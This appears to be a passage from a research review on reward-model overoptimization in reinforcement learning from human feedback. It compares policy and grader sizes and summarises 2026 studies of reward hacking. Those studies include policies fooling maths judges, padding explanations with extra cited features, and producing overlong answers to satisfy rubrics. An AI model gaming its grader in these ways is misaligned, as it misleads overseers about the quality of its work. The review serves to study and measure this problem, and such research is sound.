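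The order among steps 420 to 460 is also mostly noise. Raychev and colleagues rated a snapshot every ten steps, and ratings could jump from one snapshot to the next. In one comparison, a 4B policy trained against an untrained 4B reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460, while the policy with the trained judge fell from 577 to 501.5, which reversed their order. That fall ended the second policy's decline from its peak at step 320, during which its rating under its own judge kept rising.

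Averaged over the eight pairs, the immediate-verdict runs lost 60 points between the peak and the last snapshot, compared with 130 for the reasoning runs. But a smaller loss doesn't rule out exploitation, since the gold judge may share some errors with judges of its own kind. In the immediate-verdict run with the 4B policy and 4B judge, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the best-rated snapshot opened with the same line, yet the gold judge had rated that snapshot highly.

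None of these runs was repeated with a different random seed. The uncertainty intervals come from resampling the recorded wins and losses between stories, so they leave out variation between training runs. The order rests on two clear peaks, at steps 130 and 320, and could change with one repetition.

The ratings also come from separate fits, called arenas, each with its own set of competing policies. The 4B policy with the 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 in the arena that compared trained and untrained judges and at about 1,350 in the arena with all 16 runs, so peak ratings can't be compared across arenas. Different competitors could also slightly shift the step at which a policy peaks, but probably not from step 320 to step 130.

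### Crossing judge and policy sizes

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, designed an experiment to compare policy-judge pairs with similar size ratios but different judges, a comparison that the cross-shaped design mostly lacks. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters that solved grade-school maths problems. A judge read each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. Wang trained the policies with GRPO, using the judge's calibrated confidence that the solution was correct as the reward.

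This setting differs from overoptimization as Gao and colleagues define it, because true quality never rose first. Accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over seeds, improved by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, while the judges accepted more and more solutions. A control run that rewarded correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy's lack of progress came from the judge. Neither reward produced a detectable gain for the 0.5B policy.

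Wang therefore measured how soon and how deeply each policy fooled its judge. At the start, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, and recorded the share of wrong solutions it accepted. The fooled fraction is

h = (share of wrong solutions accepted now − share at the start) / (1 − share at the start)

The value of h is 0 at the start and would reach 1 if the judge accepted every wrong solution. The onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows, and the plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Most combinations had four runs with different seeds, and the rest had two. The table shows the results for the three Qwen2.5 judges that Wang tested with both policies.

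| Judge | Onset, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | step 14.0 | step 17.0 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| 3B | step 17.4 | step 22.5 | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| 7B | step 49.4 | step 44.8 | 0.374 | 0.414 |

Enlarging the judge about fivefold, from 1.5B to 7B, delayed the onset of overoptimization by a factor of 3.5 for the smaller policy and 2.6 for the larger one. Tripling the policy size made onset 21% later with the 1.5B judge, 29% later with the 3B judge, and only 9% sooner with the 7B judge. If only the size ratio mattered, and each doubling of it had the same proportional effect, tripling the policy should have brought onset forward by a factor of 2 to 2.4. In these runs, a is clearly negative and b is close to zero.

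Before running most of the experiment, Wang chose two comparisons to test whether the policy-to-reward-model size ratio determines how soon the reward model is fooled. One compared a 0.5B policy with a 3B reward model (ratio 0.16) against a 1.5B policy with a 7B reward model (ratio 0.20). If the ratio were the driver, the smaller pair's reward model would be fooled at about the same time or slightly later. It was fooled 2.6 times sooner, and the smaller pair's plateau was 0.40 higher. The smaller pair's KL distance at onset was also shorter, at 5.0 to 7.3 nats compared with 13.5 to 15.8, so the difference didn't come only from how fast each policy moved. The KL comparison uses only two of the four runs for the larger pair. The other comparison, with ratios of 0.32 and 0.50, showed a difference in the same direction.

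The result depends somewhat on the threshold. With onset defined as h reaching 0.5, the 1.5B policy reached onset against the 7B judge about twice as fast as the 0.5B policy, which fits a positive b. But 0.5 lies just above the 7B judge's plateau, so most runs with the smaller policy never reached it. Wang didn't adopt that result, because the difference disappeared at the lower threshold and when measured in KL distance.

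Parameter count is a rough guide to a judge's strength. Judges of 7B to 8B from three model families had plateaus from 0.37 to 0.85. Wang also measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, a higher AUC went with a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69), while the gap in skill between judge and policy had a weaker correlation with the plateau (−0.30). But with 12 combinations that shared judges and policies, Wang couldn't formally establish that AUC predicts either the onset or the plateau better than the gap does.

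Wang's results on policy size thus differ from those of Raychev and colleagues, possibly because policy size starts to matter only once the policy is about as capable as its judge. The peaks that moved in the creative-writing runs were at policy-to-judge size ratios of 1 and 2, whereas almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception was a 0.6B Qwen3 judge used to train the 1.5B policy, a ratio of 2.6. The policy reached the onset of exploitation at step 18.0 with this judge and at step 17.0 with the 1.5B judge, so there was no sign that a higher ratio speeds up exploitation. However, the 0.6B judge solved the maths problems about as well as the policy did, so it was not clearly the weaker model. Both judges also ended up accepting nearly every wrong solution, which left almost no room for a larger effect.

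## What experiments with a gold reward model can and cannot separate

A gold reward model makes true quality easy to measure. Whether an experiment can separate the effect of reward model size from that of the policy-to-reward-model size ratio depends on which policies the researchers pair with which reward models, and on what else changes with the sizes.

### Why one sweep cannot decide

The logarithm of the size ratio is log(policy size) − log(reward model size). If the policy is fixed, the first term is constant, so the ratio carries no information beyond the reward model's size. Gao and colleagues plotted β against the parameter count of their proxies. Plotting it against the size ratio would have given the same curve reversed left to right, with an equally good fit. Adding more proxies or seeds to the sweep would not change this.

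Suppose researchers have policies and reward models of 1B and 10B each, and they score overoptimization on a scale where higher is worse. The scores below are invented. The last column adds a third possibility, a threshold rule under which policy size matters only when the policy is larger than the reward model.

| Policy | Reward model | Size ratio | Absolute-size claim | Size-ratio claim | Threshold rule |
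|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1B | 10B | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10B | 1B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10B | 10B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The first two rows vary the reward model's size, and all three columns agree there. The third row, where only the policy is larger, separates the absolute-size claim from the other two. The fourth row, where both models are larger, is the only one that separates the size-ratio claim from the threshold rule. It is also the only direct test of the size-ratio claim, because its ratio matches the first row's and the claim therefore requires the same score in both rows.

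The first three rows form the smallest cross-shaped grid, in which each size varies while the other stays at a central value, so they give both slopes. Under the threshold rule, a researcher with only these rows would find that a tenfold larger reward model lowers the score by 2 and a tenfold larger policy raises it by 2. These slopes are equal and opposite, as the size-ratio claim requires, so the researcher would wrongly predict a score of 4 for the missing cell.

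No equation fitted to the eight creative-writing pairs from Raychev and colleagues could estimate the interaction between the two sizes, meaning how far the effect of one depends on the other. In a regression, the interaction is the coefficient on the product of the two log sizes, each measured from the centre of the cross at 4B. Every pair includes a 4B model, so one of the two factors is always zero, and so is the product.

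A cross is also a noisy way to test the size-ratio claim, which implies that a + b is zero. In a three-cell cross, a + b is the sum of the second and third rows' scores minus twice the first row's score. If each run has independent noise with variance σ², this quantity has variance 6σ². The direct difference between the scores of the two matched pairs has variance 2σ², so the cross needs three times as many runs per cell for the same precision, and it still requires assuming no interaction.

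### Grids that exist

A few experiments test both a small and a large policy against both a small and a large reward model. Gao and colleagues did this with two policies and two proxy reward models, but the policies differed in size by a factor of five and the proxies by a factor of 250, so no two of the four combinations have similar policy-to-reward-model size ratios.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) covers much larger models, with policies from 9B to 200B and reward models of 32B and 200B. With the 32B reward model, the average improvement from training fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest, which the paper calls inverse scaling. This could happen because larger policies start to overoptimize earlier, or because they start out better and have less room to improve. The overall gain isn't enough to tell which.

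Wang states the requirement explicitly: only a design that crosses policies with judges, and so contains pairs with similar gaps but different judges, can distinguish an effect of the gap from an effect of the judge. Wang measured the gap in ability as well as in parameters:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]

The 0.5B policy exploited the 1.5B judge at step 14, and the 1.5B policy exploited the 7B judge at step 45, although the gaps were similar, at 1.76 and 1.49. If the gap determined the timing, the two steps should have been close together.

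Even this design only partly separates the explanations. Across all 12 combinations, the onset of exploitation had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judge's AUC and 0.15 with the gap, but the uncertainty interval for the difference ran from 0.00 to 0.91. The two are hard to separate because the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale minus a constant for each policy. With two policies, the variables differ only by a shift between one policy's runs and the other's. Adding policies would help far more than adding judges.

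### Parameters as a measure of ability

Both claims are about parameter counts, but the arguments for them are about ability, which need not grow with size at the same rate in policies and graders. In Wang's experiment, tripling the policy's size raised its starting accuracy from 33% to 61%, a gain of 1.16 on the logit scale. Enlarging the judge fivefold raised its AUC on the smaller policy's answers from 0.740 to 0.885, a smaller gain in measured ability (0.99 on the logit scale) despite the larger increase in size.

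If relative ability drove overoptimization in such a setting, a regression on parameters would give b larger than −a, so the exact size-ratio claim would fail even though the idea behind it was right. Starting policies of different sizes by having them imitate the same human answers, as in the 2022 experiment, may cause the opposite error by narrowing the difference in ability between them and pulling b towards zero. Wang's two policies differed widely in ability, but policy size had no consistent effect on onset. The larger policy fooled the 7B judge sooner at a threshold of 0.5 and the 3B Qwen judge later at a threshold of 0.3. Equal logit steps in accuracy and AUC are also only roughly comparable, because the two are different quantities.

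### KL distance and training steps

Comparing policies of different sizes requires a measure of optimization that means the same thing for both, and neither of the usual measures clearly does. Gao and colleagues point out that changes unrelated to the reward can increase a policy's KL distance without moving the proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL distance. If less of a larger policy's KL distance comes from changes unrelated to the reward, it will reach the same degree of exploitation at a shorter distance, and the experiment will seem to support the size-ratio claim. If more of it does, the larger policy will look safer than it is. KL distance also adds up over the words in an answer, so a policy that writes longer answers covers more distance for the same change per word.

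Training steps have a different fault, because they also reflect how fast a policy moves. Slower movement per step would make the 6B policy in the 2022 experiment look safer, and faster movement may have made the 8B policy in the creative-writing runs look more dangerous. The training algorithm also affects speed. *Does RLHF Scale?* found that GRPO moved policies much further from their starting point than PPO did and made their answers longer.

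Comparisons between studies are harder still because papers may estimate KL distance differently. Coste and colleagues used half the average squared log probability ratio in their PPO runs, because the usual estimate, the average log probability ratio, can be negative in a finite sample. The two estimates are close for small policy changes but can differ widely for large ones, so a peak at 50 nats in one paper may not correspond to a peak at 50 nats in another.

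Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as a third measure of optimization, since it is what the optimizer increases. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against KL distance. Researchers could use the same plot to compare the gold scores of a large and a small policy at a given proxy score, without using steps or KL distance.

### Fixed comparison data

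Almost every sweep trains all its reward models on the same number of comparisons, so a larger reward model can be limited by data rather than capacity. In the extreme case, below about 2,000 comparisons in the 2022 experiment, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing. A two-by-two experiment with that little data would give nearly the same score in every cell.

Scarce data therefore makes the reward model's size look less important than it is. It also makes matched pairs look more alike, because the 10B reward model in the last row of the invented table benefits less from its size. A reader could take that similarity as support for the size-ratio claim. Giving larger reward models more data would have the reverse effect, since their advantage would then include the effect of the extra comparisons.

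### Whose answers the reward model was trained on

Developers usually train a reward model on answers from the initial policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse what happens once training has changed the policy. Let θ° be the parameters that fit people's preferences best on the initial policy's answers, and θ* the parameters that fit best on the current policy's answers. Then, by the definition of θ*,

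loss of θ° on current answers ≥ loss of θ* on current answers

In general the two are equal only at the first step of training. More comparisons of the initial policy's answers don't remove the difference, because they only bring the reward model closer to θ°. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best fit on any set of answers. Reward model size could therefore matter even with unlimited data, since a larger network can come closer to the true preferences on all answers.

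When researchers change the policy, the same mismatch can exist before optimization starts, and its effect on the result depends on who wrote the training answers:

- If the small policy wrote them and the researchers reuse the reward model for the large policy, the large policy starts on unfamiliar ground. It will seem to overoptimize more, which favours the size-ratio claim.
- If the largest models wrote them, as in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the small policies are the ones on unfamiliar ground, and larger policies will seem safer.
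- If each policy gets a reward model trained on its own answers, neither starts at a disadvantage, but the reward model's data now changes along with the policy.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no new labels. They retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy had become more likely to produce. In a summarization task with 1B models and three seeds, the trained policy's average win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. This gain does not measure how much the mismatch hurts performance, because in a separate single-seed test, moving the reference point of the KL penalty accounted for about eight of the twelve points gained. The researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which flattens them so strongly that a weight of a million would become about 1.01.

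Wang's judges were ready-made language models that had never been trained on comparisons of either policy's answers. That avoids the problem but leaves open whether the result applies to trained reward models.

### Proxy, gold and policy from one family

Gao and colleagues built all their models from GPT-3, and Raychev and colleagues built all theirs from Qwen3. Models built from the same base may make the same errors. If the proxy and gold models both overrate a kind of answer, a policy that exploits this error raises its gold score, so the exploitation looks like improvement. If larger policies exploit more of these shared errors, the estimate of b will be too low. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their synthetic setting might not match the real one.

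Wang provides some evidence on how often different graders make the same mistakes. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges during training and had a 3B Llama model, from a different developer, score them. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B judge hardly fooled the Llama model. Those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges fooled it more often, at rates between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the 7B cases were correct answers that the marking program had misread. If this pattern is general, a gold model from another family detects most of the exploitation of a weak grader but misses some of the exploitation of a strong one, which would make the benefit of a larger reward model look bigger than it is.

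*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, uses a stronger gold judge from a different family. A constant bias in that judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so the size of the proxy-gold gap means little. The paper therefore treats only divergence between the two curves during training as a sign of exploitation, since a constant bias can't cause it. This argument doesn't cover a bias that grows as the policy's answers change, which is the case to worry about.

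Raychev and colleagues suggest one way such a bias could arise. On unfamiliar answers, fine-tuned judges may drift back towards the preferences of the models they were built from. If the gold model and the proxy drift towards the same preferences, they will agree because of that drift, whether or not the answers are good. They propose comparing the gold model with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on the policy's early and late stories, but haven't run this test.

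### The gold model's size and its distance from people

In the 2022 experiment the gold model had 6B parameters, the same as the larger policy. This causes no error within the experiment, where the gold score defines quality, but it can when the result is applied to people, whose judgment the gold model represents. A 6B policy may produce answers with faults that a 6B gold model doesn't penalize but a careful person could notice. Those answers would be scored as good, which would understate overoptimization for the larger policy in particular and favour the claim that absolute reward model size, not the ratio, drives overoptimization.

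A small gold model also makes the proxies look better than they would in practice. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model it was copying. People's preferences are presumably harder to copy, so the decline in β with proxy size might be slower with human labels.

Every synthetic experiment also leaves out the errors of human labellers, which Gao and colleagues call a separate source of overoptimization and the main limitation of their work. Labellers may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, as when people training a simulated robot hand rewarded it for seeming to grasp a ball. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their labels to imitate human disagreement, but random flips favour no particular kind of answer, so a policy cannot learn to exploit them as it could a systematic preference for confident prose. Larger policies are probably better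 at producing answers that look right, so omitting this error should again pull b towards zero.

The gold model that Raychev and colleagues trained on Reddit votes agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time, but those votes were on human-written stories. Nobody has measured how well the gold model agrees with people about the stories the optimized policies wrote.

### Noise and a claim of no effect

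Training runs with identical settings can end very differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes an experiment in which a policy earned a reward only for satisfying two constraints at once. The policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the others. With one run each, two identical cells of such an experiment would give different results about half of the time.

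The runs behind this debate are less erratic but still vary. In Wang's four runs with the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs and had not reached it by step 150 in the fourth. That spread is about as wide as the gap between steps 130 and 320 in the creative-writing runs, where Raychev and colleagues ran each pair once. The comparison is a little unfair to Raychev and colleagues, because the fooled fraction plateaus close to 0.5 with the 7B judge, so small fluctuations greatly change the step at which it crosses 0.5. With the 3B judge, the earliest and latest crossings in four runs differed by a factor of about 1.5.

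Even unbiased noise favors the absolute-size claim over the ratio claim. The absolute-size claim says that policy size has no effect, and an experiment too noisy to detect an effect will appear to support it. Finding no difference is evidence that any difference is small only if the experiment could have detected a larger one.

Wang avoided this trap in one comparison by specifying before the runs that two 3B judges from different families would count as equivalent if their plateaus differed by no more than 0.15. The measured difference was 0.018, with an interval from −0.106 to 0.143, which excludes differences larger than the margin. No comparison between policy sizes has had such a test.

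### Policies too weak to manipulate a grader

If relative size matters mainly because policies identify and target their grader's weaknesses, experiments with weak policies will miss its effect and favour the absolute-size claim. The answers that fooled Wang's judges show that these policies are far from manipulating their graders. In one example, the 1.5B policy had to total the pictures drawn by three people. It worked out each person's number correctly but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

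Wang examined 40 answers that fooled each judge and found arithmetic slips in 10 under the 1.5B judge, 12 under the 3B judge and 9 under the 7B judge. If the policies had learned to exploit a weak judge's arithmetic, these slips would have been more common under the weak judge. Instead, the policies seem to have become more likely to write fluent solutions, some of them wrong, that the judges had accepted from the start.

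### An experiment that would separate the claims

The table shows the size ratios in a full grid of four policies and four reward models, each four times the size of the last.

| | 0.5B reward model | 2B reward model | 8B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5B policy** | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| **2B policy** | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| **8B policy** | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| **32B policy** | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

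In the grid of policy and reward model sizes, a policy-to-reward-model size ratio of 1 occurs at four scales, and ratios of 4 and 1/4 occur at three each. Under the absolute-size claim, overoptimization is the same throughout each column, where the reward model's size is fixed. Under the size-ratio claim, it is the same along each diagonal, where the ratio is fixed. Under the threshold rule, it stays the same down a column until the policy becomes larger than the reward model, then rises.

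The grid would use four seeds per cell, or 64 runs. In Wang's runs with the 3B judge, onset varied by about 20% between seeds. At that noise level, 64 runs would estimate the effect of doubling the policy with a standard error of about 1%, assuming each doubling of either size changes onset by a constant proportion. Wang's results imply that doubling the judge delays onset by roughly 50% to 70%, so an effect of policy size one tenth as strong should be detectable. Runs with stronger judges would be noisier. Before starting, the researchers would need to decide how small b must be, relative to a, to count as zero.

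The gold model should be larger than 32B and belong to a different family than the policies and proxies. An earlier experiment used a 70B gold model with a 4B policy. Adding a second gold model from a third family would show which declines depend on the choice of gold model. Human ratings of the peak and final answers in the four matched cells would show whether either gold model agrees with human judgment.

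All the reward models should train on the same pool of comparisons, with equal numbers of answers from each of the four policies, so that no policy's initial answers are unfamiliar to them. The pool should be large enough that the 32B reward model is noticeably better than the 8B one.

A second set of reward models, with different sizes but the same validation loss, would separate size from accuracy. In the fit from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, quadrupling a reward model's size lowers its validation loss by about 6%. Researchers could train an 8B reward model on few enough comparisons that its loss matches the 2B model's, then train the same policies against both. If both led to the same peak gold reward for every policy, size would matter only through accuracy. If the 8B model still did better, size would matter in some other way. They should measure the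 loss on the training prompts, with answers from the policy being trained, because *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that accuracy on other prompts was a poorer guide to which reward model would produce the better policy.

Best-of-n sampling should come first in every cell because it involves no training, so differences in learning speed can't affect the results. Reinforcement learning runs in the same cells would then show what training adds. Each run has to continue well past its peak, and the researchers should report the peak's position in KL distance, steps and proxy score, along with the proxy-gold gap and the fall after the peak. If b is zero in KL distance and positive in steps, larger policies exploit the grader in fewer steps but can't exploit it further.

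Even this grid would measure manipulation only if some of its policies were capable of it. Gao and colleagues consider it plausible that manipulation would come with a sudden break in the trend, which a straight line fitted through all 16 cells would smooth over. Researchers would therefore have to examine the 32B row separately, and a flat result there would apply only to policies of that ability.

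## Training against stronger and weaker graders

Better training data or clearer instructions can make a grader more accurate without making it larger, and a large model can be a poor grader. Several studies from 2026 train one policy against graders of different quality. None of them controls the grader's size, so they can't supply a value for a. They rarely change the policy, so they provide little evidence about b. They do test an idea behind both claims, that a larger grader helps because it makes fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

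### Grader accuracy and grader size

Before their rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders. Each candidate judged whether a 7B policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions met each rubric criterion. The researchers checked these judgments against the majority vote of their panel of three stronger models. In the table, "wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the candidate accepted but the panel rejected.

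| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B has about a sixth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, but its agreement with the panel was less than two points lower. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than GPT-OSS-20B but did far worse, almost entirely because it credited criteria that the answers didn't meet. If protection against overoptimization depends on parameter count, the 30B grader should protect a 7B policy slightly better than the 20B one, but if it depends on accuracy, the 30B grader should do much worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained against neither, so their work doesn't test which prediction is right.

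A grader's measured accuracy also depends on which policy's answers it marks. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) tested a grader that checks only whether a maths answer is in the required format. Its AUC for predicting whether the whole answer succeeded was 0.92 before the policy was optimized and 0.51, about chance, afterwards. The grader still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly. The policy had learned the format, so nearly all its remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format check can't detect. A drop in measured accuracy as a policy improves therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has become too capable for its grader.

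### One policy, two graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7B policy in medicine and in science, once in each domain with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used GRPO with identical settings. As in their sweep of policy sizes, they tracked the exploitation rate (the share of new credits that the whole panel rejects). Every 50 steps, they also tested the medical policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, using GPT-4.1 to mark the answers.

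| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Both medical runs started from a HealthBench score of 0.214. With the weaker grader, the score rose and then fell while the grader's reward kept climbing, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. By step 450 the policy had lost about a fifth of its gain (19% based on the paper's listed scores, although its text gives 25%). With the stronger grader, the score stayed roughly level from step 300 onwards.

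Similarly, the panel's rewards peaked in the middle of training with the weaker grader and near the end with the stronger one. In all four runs, the training grader's reward was highest at or just before the last checkpoint.

Both claims predict that a larger reward model helps a fixed policy, so these results fit both if GPT-OSS-120B is the larger grader, but it is unknown whether it is. The two graders were also trained differently, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

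### What remained under the stronger grader

Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the whole panel rejected between 15% and 28% of new credits. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases of wrong credit from the four runs, and the descriptions fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the grader credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it treated something the answer left unstated as if the answer had stated it. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

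The weaker grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but both made nearly the same mix of errors, and that mix barely changed during training.

Some of these remaining rejections may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' grading with that of medical experts on a separate set of answers, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, within the panel models' range of 79.7 to 80.9, while the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3.

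A more serious problem came from the rubrics. The three panel models compared answers from the final medical policy, trained with the stronger grader, with answers from the initial policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the initial policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

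The researchers attribute this to the rubric, which gives 90.2% of its weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore gain reward by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. Their evidence is correlational. HealthBench also gives most of its weight (76.1%) to things an answer should contain, so higher HealthBench scores can't rule out this kind of exploitation.

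When the panel judged answers without the rubric, overall quality fell less with the stronger grader than with the weaker one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a grader of any size that applied these rubrics perfectly would still reward overlong answers. Whether the stronger-grader run counts as overoptimized depends on the gold standard, because the panel's rubric scores didn't fall but its judgments without the rubric did.

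### Seven deliberately faulty graders

The panel only approximates the truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data include credentials. The policy, a 4B Qwen3 model, receives the rules, the features and the decision, and writes a short explanation of the decision. The program finds every smallest set of features that is enough to settle the decision, then scores the features that the explanation cites:

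true reward = 2PR / (P + R) − penalties

P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of these sets. R is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The penalties apply to explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision. If an explanation cites eight features and only three matter, P is 0.375, R is 1 and the reward is 0.55.

The researchers then built seven graders, each with one fault, and trained the policy against each for 150 steps. The table also gives each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations (0.5 is chance). The researchers measured this on constructed examples, without using the policy. Where they trained with two random seeds, the table gives the average.

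| Grader | Selection error | True reward after training | Loss against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward (control) | 0 | 0.871 | – |
| Checks that the cited features are enough, ignores extras | 0.209 | 0.653 | 0.218 |
| Checks coverage (R) only, ignores extras | 0.193 | 0.692 | 0.179 |
| Checks the decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 | 0.157 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 | 0.050 |
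| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.663 | 0.208 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 | 0.230 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.825 | 0.046 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.858 | 0.014 |
| Language model (Claude Haiku) reads the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 | 0.006 |

The policy started at 0.731, after training to imitate example explanations. The control runs show that the task left room to improve.

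The policy learned to exploit the two graders that ignore extra features by padding its explanations, citing seven or eight features where the control policy cited about four. In one run, the grader that checks whether the cited features are enough gave an average score of 0.940 on held-out rules, while the true reward was 0.667. The explanations didn't get longer in words, so a length check would have missed the padding.

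The grader that checks only the decision gave every explanation in a group the same full score on 137 of the 150 steps. Training compares answers within a group, so the policy learned nothing on those steps and ended close to where it began. Graders that misread at random gave a weaker training signal, and their scores ended below the true reward. The graders that confused related features or lacked a rule gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, so they did little harm. The language model grader also did little harm.

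The loss was smaller when the researchers rewrote the training program in a different software framework and trained ten more policies, from two model families, against the grader that checks whether the cited features are enough. All ten had lower true reward than the control, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested three possible reasons for the gap (the number of trained parameters and two differences in numerical precision), and none explained it.

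### How often a grader errs, and how

The faulty graders partly test whether the type of error matters more than its rate. Three of them have a selection error of about 0.2: the two that ignore extra features and the one that randomly misreads 15% of the time. In the original runs, the type of error hardly mattered, and all three caused losses between 0.179 and 0.218. In the rewritten program, using the closest match to the original settings, it mattered a great deal. The first two caused losses of 0.088 and 0.122, while the random misreader caused a loss of only 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero.

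Arunkumar and colleagues argue that the type of grader error matters in both. The graders that ignore extras gave every explanation in a group the same score on up to half of the steps, so they caused a similar loss with fewer updates. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that graders that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that score too low. The estimate from the rewritten program is 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

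*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) separated the type of grader error from the error rate more cleanly. Its policy was a network of about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate never changed. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64.

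Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and averaged 16% when all problems shared one. The policy's accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. In the shared case, the share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, so the 16% average isn't clearly higher than the initial 13%. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

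The exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't produce this effect, because two answers with the same score keep their initial relative odds. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the network's shared parameters. Suppose the grader accepts 17 as the answer to one problem. Rewarding it there makes 17 slightly more likely on the other problems too, and training on problems where the grader rejects 17 makes it less likely again. If the grader accepts 17 on every problem, this correction doesn't happen. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

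They also trained against a grader that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared error left the policy with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% after removing the same number of problem-specific errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. Padding resembles the shared error because extra features go unpenalized on every question, whereas random misreading favours no particular answer.

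A grader's error rate is also insufficient in theory. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards from automated checks). Let p be the probability that the grader accepts the policy's answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy's accuracy is p(1 − q), so its rate of change is

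(1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q)

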